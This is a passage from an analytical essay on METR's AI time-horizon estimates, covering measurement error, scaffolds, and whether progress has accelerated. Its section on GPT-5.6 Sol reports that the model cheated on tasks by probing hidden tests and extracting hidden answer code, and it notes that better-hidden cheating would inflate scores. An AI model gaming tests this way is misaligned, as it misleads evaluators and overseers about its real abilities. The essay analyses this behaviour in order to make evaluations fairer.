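The growing error corresponds to *b* = 1.13, which would mean that horizons actually double every 148 days rather than every 131. It matters much less when comparing GPT-5 with Opus 4.5, because the error is nearly the same at both of their horizons. Two models with equal measured horizons would still have equal horizons after correcting for the error.

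ErnestScribbler could not test one error of this kind. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. In that case *b* is below 1, and horizons grow faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this. For now, the finding that the doubling time hardly changes applies only to the errors that the reanalysis tested.

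Failed attempts could have a similar effect. Ord noted that humans succeeded at about 50% of tasks at 1.5 hours and a little over 20% at 12 hours. Dividing the task times by these rates would lengthen them to 3 hours and nearly 60 hours. Two models with horizons of 1.5 and 12 hours would then be more than four doublings apart instead of three. The doubling time nevertheless changed by less than 10%, which is reassuring about the trend but less so about comparisons between models with the longest horizons.

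Errors can also depend on the kind of work. METR's contractors had more experience with software tasks than with machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. If the cybersecurity times are too long as a result, a model that is especially good at cybersecurity gets too much credit compared with one that is better at ordinary programming. This error doesn't cancel out when the two models are compared, even if they have similar horizons.

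A paired bootstrap can account for the random error in human completion times. In each resample, the analyst also resamples the human attempts at each task, recomputes the task's human time, and uses that time for both models.

### Measuring AI against people's success rates

Human success rates can also set the level of reliability expected of a model. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model succeeds more often than METR's human participants did, which is where their success curves cross. By this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

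The idea is attractive because people also fail long tasks, so an arbitrary 50% threshold may be a strange test of whether AI has reached human level. But the result is very sensitive to the human data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses the same approach and gets a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks as the people METR hired, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

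Two nearly parallel curves may cross very far away, and a slight change in the steepness of either one moves the crossing point a long way. METR's 50% horizon avoids this problem because it doesn't use human success rates.

The author replies that the estimated date at which AI reaches human level changes much less, from early to late 2026. But both dates define human level by the performance of the people METR timed. About half of those people's attempts failed, many for reasons unrelated to how hard the task is for AI, so a model could outperform them without matching a well-motivated professional.

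### How well human time predicts difficulty

On METR's own tasks, human completion time predicts AI success well. The correlation in the 2025 study is strong (−0.91) partly because the tasks take people anywhere from one second to about thirty hours. If the tasks covered half as many doublings of human time, with the same scatter around the trend line, the correlation would be about −0.74.

Nguyen and Fithian propose a rough standard for how well human times should predict difficulty. They estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results, then plot it against the logarithm of human time. Difficulty should rise by at least 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of log human time. If the relationship is a straight line, this means that human time explains at least half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite meets this standard overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes,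 where the curve is flat.

If human time predicts difficulty poorly, a model with a much longer horizon can have only a slightly higher success rate. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and another a horizon of eight hours. The weaker model passes 50% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of human time, the stronger model passes 86% of the same tasks. With a slope of 0.1, it passes only 57%, and a user would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

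Nguyen and Fithian assume for their analysis that the human times are measured well, so their standard can't detect an error that stretches the whole time scale evenly, as in the example with *b* = 1.13. Difficulty would still rise along a straight line, and the correlation would be exactly the same.

### Horizons in other fields

In a July 2025 study, METR examined whether horizons also grow exponentially outside its own suite. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some information about how long the tasks take people, and it ran no new agents on most of them. It then fitted nearly the same logistic curve, adding a term for the chance of guessing correctly on multiple-choice questions.

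Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. It worked less well on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test with a much steeper slope. OpenAI's o4-mini scored high on that test, and the shortcut gave it a far longer horizon than the detailed results support.

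Horizons for mathematics, science questions and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Agents that operate a computer by sight or through web pages had much shorter horizons but improved at a similar pace, about two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of their weakness, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined in one such test. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

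Few of the benchmarks have data on human completion times as good as METR's, so the agreement between fields is weaker evidence than you would expect from their number.

| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Annotators' estimates |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | Length of demonstrations, divided by people's success rate |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | A METR researcher's own attempts at practice questions |
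| Mock AIME (mathematics contest) | The length of the exam, divided among its questions by assumption |

For Mock AIME, METR divided 180 minutes among 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives times of roughly 5 to 24 minutes. It then adjusted these times by assuming that good students answer the first question correctly 98% of the time and the last 10% of the time. If METR divided by these rates, as it did for OSWorld, the last question counts as about four hours. More than half of the range between the first and last questions, measured in doublings, would then come from the assumed success rates.

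In a comment on the website Transformer, Witkin argues that the benchmarks share sources of error, namely such guesses, unrealistic tasks and AI companies' efforts to train for these very benchmarks, so their agreement can't confirm METR's trend. He is right that the nine benchmarks are not fully independent evidence. METR also concedes that benchmark tasks are easier to train for than real work and that researchers may build benchmarks in fields where progress is imminent. But poor estimates of human time are a less convincing explanation for the similar trends. Misjudging every task in a benchmark by the same factor would leave its doubling time unchanged, and errors that grow with task length would have to be similar across very different kinds of work to produce similar trends.

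### Where longer does not mean harder

METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25. With a slope that low, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.25 would still pass 22% of 32-hour tasks.

Video understanding failed this test. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups were 1 and 45 minutes, the slope was only about 0.14. At that slope, the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes, and it would be absurd to conclude that it had a time horizon of over sixteen hours.

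A long video might contain only a short relevant passage, so METR also looked at CG-Bench, which records the length of the passages needed to answer each question. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant length lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't require more reasoning steps than questions about short ones.

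Nguyen and Fithian cite this result as evidence of a weak link between human time and AI success. But METR tested the length of the video, not the time a person needs to answer. Someone who can skip through a one-hour video may find the answer in two minutes. METR could not find timings of people doing this, so human time may predict difficulty much better than video length does.

The price of a task was no better as a substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly correlated with what the job paid. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the results of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, but hardly those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions correctly. A benchmark can therefore be suitable for estimating the time horizons of weak models but become unsuitable as models improve.

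*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026) found that in ordinary work, too, AI's success rate fell only gradually as tasks got longer. Experienced workers judged AI responses to thousands of representative tasks from the labour market, and a response counted as a success if the worker thought it needed no human intervention. Newer models improved on both short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do work of a certain length.

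They also report that the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. That seems much faster than METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months, but a flat curve produces short doubling times by itself. In the shared-slope equation, log₂ *h* is the model's ability α divided by the slope β. If α, and with it the log-odds of success on every task, rises by *r* per month, log₂ *h* rises by *r*/β per month, so

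doubling time = β/*r* months.

Models that improve at the same rate can have different horizon doubling times, depending on how steeply success falls as human completion time rises. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.1 per month on every task, horizons double every six months when the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling of human completion time, and every two months when they fall by 0.2.

If the slope in the labour-market data were 0.2, for example, a doubling time of 2.7 months would mean that the log-odds of success rose by 0.07 per month. On METR's tasks, a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 4.3 months imply a rise of 0.14 per month. Horizons would then double faster in the labour-market data even though the log-odds rose half as fast. Doubling times from different fields are therefore comparable only if the slopes are similar.

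An analyst can still compare two models when human time is only weakly related to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single scale of difficulty may describe such tasks well even if human time doesn't predict where each task falls on it. The analyst can then compare the models' abilities on that scale, or compare their success rates on the same tasks, as METR recommends when a horizon would be less informative.

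## GPT-5.6 Sol: how scoring and test conditions change the estimate

Comparing two models on the same tasks is fair only if a success means the same thing for both. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its enlarged suite and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in ReAct, one of its standard scaffolds. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

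| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first two estimates, 11.3 and 71 hours, are more than eleven months of progress apart at METR's January pace of one doubling every 131 days. The choice between them also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. At 71 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both, though METR considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours.

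METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it relies partly on the trend, so it can't also be evidence that the trend continued. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

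### What each rule measures

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions on one task to learn about hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at 8-hour tasks. It passes 40 and fails 30 without cheating, and passes the other 30 by cheating. It also passes 80% of its runs at 30-minute tasks, all without cheating. Its success rate on the 8-hour tasks is 40% if the cheated runs count as failures and 70% if they count as passes. Fitting METR's curve to the 30-minute rate and each of these 8-hour rates gives very different horizons.

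| Treatment of cheating | Success at 8 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 of 100 | 4.3 hours |
| Discard | 40 of 70 | 16.5 hours |
| Success | 70 of 100 | 625 hours |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate measures how often the agent completes tasks within the rules, which is useful to someone who needs honest work done. But the rate depends on the agent's inclination to cheat as well as its skill, because an agent that could have solved a task honestly gets no credit if it cheated.

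If cheating counts as success, the success rate is the chance that the scoring program accepts the submission. Finding loopholes is a skill that matters for security. But the human time no longer applies to what the agent did, because a person needed eight hours to do the work that the agent bypassed.

Discarding the runs can bias the result. It gives the agent's success rate without cheating only if the agent would have passed the discarded runs as often as the rest, which here means about 17 of the 30. An agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have passed fewer. If the agent would have failed all 30, the correct horizon is 4.3 hours, and discarding them makes the estimate almost four times that long.

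Discarding runs in which the agent cheated can also remove a whole task, if the agent cheated in every run. METR lost several informative long tasks this way. The remaining tasks may be easier, or they may only have fewer loopholes. Having fewer long tasks also makes it harder to rule out very high estimates, which helps explain the upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

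The bootstrap doesn't account for any of this, because each run keeps METR's score in every redraw. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 5-to-40-hour interval excludes the 71-hour estimate, and the 13-to-11,400-hour interval excludes the 11.3-hour estimate.

### Catching the cheating

All three rules depend on METR knowing which runs involved cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores.

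In the example, if the reviewers missed a third of the cheating, the agent would appear to pass 50 of its 100 long runs honestly. Its horizon under METR's standard rule would then be 8 hours instead of 4.3. A newer model could therefore seem much better just because it hides its cheating better.

Better access to a model can instead lower its score. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the text that the model writes while working out what to do. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had already detected many cases of cheating. If testers can read only one model's reasoning, they will probably catch more of that model's cheating and give it a lower score.

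Testers can estimate how much cheating their checks miss by trying them on runs where they already know whether the model cheated. METR has published a dataset, MALT, that could help. It contains examples of behaviour that undermines a test, some that arose naturally and some that were prompted.

METR also believes the amount of cheating depends on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. A clearer warning against shortcuts might therefore change the same model's estimated horizon.

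### Does the scaffold matter?

ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, sees the result and continues. Before each action in Triframe, METR's other standard scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The agent then carries out the highest-rated one.

Programmers use Claude Code, which Anthropic optimised for its own models, or OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, more often than METR's scaffolds. Some people therefore suspected that METR's scaffolds were limiting the models' performance. In February, METR (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the enlarged suite.

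Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Doubling the smaller share in each comparison gives p-values of about 0.99 and 0.29, so neither difference is statistically significant.

The result for GPT-5 is still consistent with a sizeable difference between scaffolds. If the Codex estimate had the same standard error as GPT-5's published one (0.52 doublings) and the errors correlated at 0.8, a share of 14.5% would correspond to a horizon about 20% shorter in Codex. If METR instead redrew the tasks separately for each scaffold, the horizon would be about 40% shorter.

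METR looked for technical faults in tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the standard scaffold. It found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it re-scored those runs. METR looked only for faults that hurt Claude Code and Codex, which biased the comparison in their favour. They still didn't come out ahead, so this bias doesn't undermine METR's conclusion.

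The runs also suggest that Claude Code and Codex had no advantage because people usually use them interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended its work by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, realised that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a similar pattern. With the same model, some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per solved task as others, but success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. Only the largest difference in success rate was statistically significant.

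Eight points can still matter when two models are close. With a success rate near 50% and a slope of 0.6, eight points correspond to about half a doubling of the time horizon, which is nearly the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The effect can be much larger on other tests. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, switching to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's accuracy.

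METR's preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in Triframe. A tester has to decide before the comparison whether to give both models the same scaffold or give each its best one. Using the same scaffold shows which model does better under those conditions, while using each model's best one compares two complete agents, which is closer to what a user chooses between.

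Testers who give each model its best scaffold should choose the scaffold on a separate development set, as METR does. If they tried several scaffolds on the test tasks and kept the highest score, they would partly be selecting for luck. A fair comparison also requires similar amounts of tuning for both models. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other model would need equally good help.

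### Budgets, restarts and repairs

An agent that runs out of tokens fails even if it was close to a solution. In the scaffold comparison, Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Giving both models the same budget wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because one may need more tokens for the same work.

METR checked how the results changed with the number of tokens used, counting every run that was unfinished at each point as a failure. If the results are still improving near the end of the token budget, the budget may be too small. METR was worried about this for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so it repeated the test with 32 million tokens, but the horizon barely changed. Time limits need a similar check, especially if one model's servers are slower.

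Both models should also get the same number of runs per task, with the same rules for repeating runs. METR often has to restart runs because its software breaks. This is harmless if the fault has nothing to do with the agent's performance. But if testers look for faults only in failed runs, they give the agent extra chances. In the extreme case, where every failure gets a second attempt, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 75%.

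Repairing tasks can distort a comparison in the same way. If METR clarifies confusing instructions after testing an older model, a newer model attempts an easier task. The tester then has to rerun the older model on the repaired version or leave the task out for both. The same applies to tasks METR has replaced.

### Training on similar tasks

A model may also do better because its developer trained it on similar work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models, and most were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning tasks. OpenAI has said it specifically targets these skills in its Codex models. A company could therefore raise its models' horizons by collecting more such tasks for training, and solving just one or two more of the 14 would make a noticeable difference.

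The post doesn't accuse companies of doing this to improve their position on METR's chart. Such training can make a model more useful, but the gain may not carry over to other kinds of software work. Memorising a published solution is worse, because the model may fail on even a slightly different task.

For its private tasks, METR uses only providers that agree not to retain data, which helps keep the tasks out of training sets. Repeating the analysis without the public tasks can reveal some memorisation, but not whether a developer trained on similar private tasks. Testing how far the model's skill extends would require a new set of tasks of a different kind.

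### A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new version of a model has a longer 50% horizon than the old one. The tester writes down the following plan before seeing any results from the test tasks:

1. Name the exact version of each model and record any safeguards that might make it refuse a task.
2. Fix the test tasks and their human times. Keep a separate development set, and mark the public tasks so that the analysis can be repeated without them.
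3. Use the same scaffold for both versions and spend the same amount of time tuning each on the development set. Then fix the prompts, which must state clearly what counts as cheating.
4. Give both versions six runs per task with the same time limit and a budget of 16 million tokens. If either version's results are still improving near the limit, double the budget and rerun both.
5. Restart a run only for technical faults on a list written in advance, and decide before looking at its score.
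6. If a task turns out to be broken, repair it and rerun both versions, or drop it for both.
7. Have two people review every suspicious run without telling them which version produced it. Have them also review a random sample of the other runs to estimate how much cheating the checks missed.
8. Compute the ratio of the two horizons with a paired bootstrap under all three scoring rules. When discarding runs, use only tasks on which both versions have honest runs, and report how many tasks this removes.
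9. Call the new version better only if the whole interval for the ratio is above 1 both when cheating counts as failure and when the runs are discarded. Publish the results under all three rules in any case.

Suppose the new version is the agent from the earlier example. In its 100 runs on 8-hour tasks, the old version passes 45 honestly, fails 50 honestly and cheats in 5. Both versions pass 80% of their runs on 30-minute tasks.

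| Treatment of cheating | Old version's horizon | New version's horizon | Ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 5.6 hours | 4.3 hours | 0.76 |
| Discard | 6.6 hours | 16.5 hours | 2.5 |
| Success | 8 hours | 625 hours | 78 |

The tester can't call the new version better, since it is behind when cheating counts as failure. More runs wouldn't help, because the results differ by how cheating is scored. Without cheating, the old version would have passed between 45 and 50 of its long runs and the new one between 40 and 70. The new version's time horizon without cheating could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 110 times the old version's, a wider range than the table suggests.

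To narrow this range, the tester has to close the loopholes and run both versions again. If the old version then passes 47% of its runs on 8-hour tasks and the new one passes 55%, their horizons are 6.4 and 12.8 hours, a twofold difference. The paired bootstrap can show whether the choice of tasks could easily produce a difference that large.

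## METR's November 2026 update: testing whether progress has sped up

METR's suite clearly shows that models have improved since GPT-4, but it can't establish whether Claude Opus 4.5 is better than GPT-5. On the January 2026 suite, Opus 4.5's time horizon is 6.5 doublings longer than GPT-4's, and each estimate has a standard error of roughly half a doubling. Testing whether progress has sped up is harder than either comparison, because it means detecting a change in how fast horizons grow.

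### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* · *d*

Here *d* is a model's release date in days and *b* is the number of doublings per day. The horizon doubles every 1/*b* days, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Six models from METR's January estimates are enough to see how this works.

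| Model | Days after GPT-4 | 50% horizon | log₂ of the horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0 | 3.5 min | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 237 | 3.6 min | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 min | 5.91 |
| o3 | 764 | 121 min | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 min | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 320 min | 8.32 |

The best-fitting line has *b* = 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of 137 days. METR's own fit for models since 2023, which uses more models, gives 131 days.

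Suppose the six estimates had unrelated errors, each with a standard error of half a doubling. The standard error of *b* would then be

0.5 / √( Σ (*d* − *d̄*)² ) = 0.00057,

where *d̄* is the average release date. That is only 8% of *b*, so the z-score for the trend is about 13. With unrelated errors, the z-score for the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 was 0.78. The errors are about the same size in both calculations, but the trend covers 986 days of progress and the gap only 109.

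### Why the interval needs new tasks

If the errors in the horizon estimates were uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the doubling time would run from 119 to 162 days. If they had a correlation of 0.8 and the shared part raised or lowered every horizon equally, the interval would shrink to 128 to 147 days, because moving the whole trend line up or down doesn't change its slope.

But some shared errors change the slope of the line. If the long tasks in a suite happen to be easy for AI, the newer models' horizons all come out too long while GPT-4's stays the same. The points could still lie close to a straight line, but the line would be too steep. An ordinary regression estimates uncertainty from how far the points scatter around the line, so its estimate would not include this error.

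A paired bootstrap can include this error if it covers every model instead of just two. Each redraw produces a new horizon for every model from the same list of tasks, and a line fitted to those horizons gives one doubling time. The middle 95% of those doubling times is the interval.

METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks.

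### Start dates, models and suites

In January, METR published doubling times for three starting dates.

| Models released | Old suite, TH1 (95% interval) | Enlarged suite, TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the enlarged suite, so the 196-day figure in the last column is based on old estimates for those models and new ones for later models.

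In both columns, progress seems to become about twice as fast from the first row to the last. But the periods overlap, each row uses fewer models than the one above, and METR gives no interval for the last row. On the old suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes 196 days, the estimate for the whole series. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January estimates, METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 came from only six data points.

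A single model can also change the result considerably. The line through the six models above gives a doubling time of 151 days without the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and 112 days without the March 2023 version. The two versions have almost the same horizon, so leaving out the March version makes the line start eight months later and the same rise look much faster. Leaving out Opus 4.5 changes the doubling time by only one day, because that model is almost exactly on the line.

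Claude Opus 4.6 contributed more than most models to the impression that progress had sped up, as Lee observed in April when he asked whether the apparent speedup was a statistical artifact. The line through the six models predicts a horizon of 7.4 hours at Opus 4.6's release date. METR's first estimate, made before it corrected its fitting mistake, was 14.5 hours, almost twice as long. But adding this point to the other six lowers the doubling time only from 137 to 130 days, so one record, even an impressive one, is poor evidence of a new trend.

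METR limits its chart to public models and sometimes lacks the capacity to test a new release. For the enlarged suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available or had been far from the leading models when released. Missing models matter most at the beginning and end of a period, where a single point has the most influence on the slope.

The change of suite affected the doubling time more than most individual models did. The same six models give a doubling time of 172 days with the old suite's horizons and 137 days with the new suite's. About three quarters of the increase in slope comes from the two GPT-4 versions, whose horizons fell, and the rest comes from the four newer models. Progress since 2023 therefore looks faster on the enlarged suite mainly because GPT-4 looks weaker. The lower estimate for GPT-4 may be more accurate, but it isn't evidence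 that progress sped up in 2025.

METR's correction in March worked in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so those errors seem less important.

### What the new suite adds

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on how well public models do work relevant to AI research and development. The update's new task suite, TH2, addresses the shortage of long tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

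The update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, which means horizons grow tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated that rate after the January update, compared with about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and can no longer grow so quickly. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

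But a doubling time of 110 days lies inside the January interval of 107 to 161 days, so it is good evidence that fast growth has continued and weak evidence that growth has become faster than the trend since 2023. It suggests a dramatic acceleration when compared with the original seven months and a slowdown when compared with the 89 days since 2024, but both comparisons mix different periods, models and tasks.

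Adding longer tasks should make estimates of the strongest models' horizons depend less on extrapolation, but it also makes the trend depend more on estimates of how long people take. Over three years, a doubling time of 110 days produces 1.2 more doublings than one of 125 days. That whole difference could come from METR overestimating human times for its longest tasks by slightly more than a factor of two, if its estimates for the shortest tasks were right. METR devotes an appendix of the update to estimating difficulty and timing people.

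The update also includes diagnostics for the time horizons. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended interpreting horizons alongside plots of how task difficulty changes with human time, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A flat stretch in such a plot can make progress appear to accelerate.

Suppose models' ability grows steadily and their horizons normally double every six months. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, each doubling of human time adds only a fifth of the usual difficulty. Horizons would cross that stretch, which is almost four doublings, in less than five months and then return to their old pace, without developers doing anything differently. If difficulty also levels off somewhere among the longer tasks in TH2, the same thing could happen again at much longer horizons.

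This is a reason to compare horizons with a measure that doesn't depend on human time in the same way. METR has built a separate capability index, MCI. If an index and the horizons both steepen at the same point, a flat stretch in the time scale is a less likely explanation. But the two measures would be only partly independent if they used many of the same runs.

### Work that needs judgement

METR also tested models on judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

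METR still saw progress at designing evaluations. It rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful or the two statements cover different models. Newsroom America doesn't explain the difference.

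Two such ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are ordered, but they don't measure how far apart the models are, so they can't show whether models improved faster this year than last. A count of useful designs would be a proper measurement, but it can stay at zero for a long time while models improve. For example, if a model produced 20 designs and none was useful, its true chance of producing a useful one could still be as high as 14%. The results also depend on the researchers who score the designs, who may disagree or become stricter as they see better work.

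METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

The weaker results limit how broadly the 3.6-month doubling time applies. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models heavily on such work, and most of METR's original tasks can also be checked this way.

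Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same limitation in other data. Progress had accelerated on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but not visibly on WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine learning problems without access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that setting. It also warns that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before the arrival of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so a change would be hard to detect.

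### How long a speed-up takes to show

The usual test for acceleration fits a line that can bend on a chosen date:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* · *d* + *c* · max(0, *d* − *d*₀)

The slope is *b* before the date *d*₀ and *b* + *c* after it, so progress has sped up if *c* is above zero. The analyst should choose *d*₀ for a reason independent of the data, such as the first release of a new type of model. Trying many dates and keeping the one with the sharpest bend would too often show an acceleration that isn't real, just as running many significance tests produces too many false positives.

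A slope estimated over a short period is very uncertain. If models appear at a steady rate, doubling the period doubles both the number of models and the time they span, which makes the standard error of the slope almost three times smaller.

Suppose horizons doubled every 131 days for two years and then began doubling faster. A new model appears every two months, and each estimate has an independent error of half a doubling. The table gives the approximate power to detect the change by fitting a separate line to each period and comparing them.

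| Time since the change | Power if the doubling time falls to 110 days | Power if it falls to 69 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 22% |
| 1 year | 11% | 91% |
| 2 years | 32% | Almost 100% |

The first change raises the speed by about a fifth, and the second multiplies it by 1.9. Data like METR's could be enough to detect the larger change within a year or so, but would probably not be enough to detect the smaller one even after two years. Shared errors would make the changes easier to detect if they mostly cancelled, while errors that change the line's slope would make them harder to detect.

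Finding "no significant acceleration" over a few months is therefore uninformative. But if progress has been nearly twice as fast since late 2025, the trend in public models' horizons should by now have a visible bend, provided that the speedup applied to those models and that METR can measure the newest ones accurately. A single line fitted through several years of data would average the old and new slopes, so the overall doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't settle whether progress has sped up.

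### A steeper line at Anthropic

METR did estimate a speedup in a different measure, Anthropic's index of benchmark results, which it estimated had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 and based on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff.

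This index combines test scores into points, not a length of human working time, and it covers one company instead of the leading models from all companies. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it includes three internal models better than any the public has seen. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR's chart leaves out internal models, so it could show no change even if this estimate is right.

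The difference between one company's progress and the field's could matter just as much. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind and ends in front has to improve faster than the frontier, even if the frontier advances steadily.

A one-time jump can also resemble a faster trend. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, apart from a sudden gain of 8 points halfway through the latest year. A straight line fitted to that year's models has a slope of 27 points a year, 1.8 times the old one, even though the pace was 15 both before and after the jump. The slope after the jump distinguishes the two cases, but at first there are very few models from which to estimate it.

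In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change, could explain the results from the public models alone. He argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is the right kind of evidence because the internal models came after the supposed jump. But there are only three of them, and a second jump would be hard to distinguish from a lasting change of pace.

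METR's best guess is that progress more broadly has sped up by a factor of about two, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez adds that the estimate concerns tasks that are easy to measure, so the weak results on judgement limit this finding too.

METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and it rejected greater computing power as the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement about the cause.

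### Trends that bend

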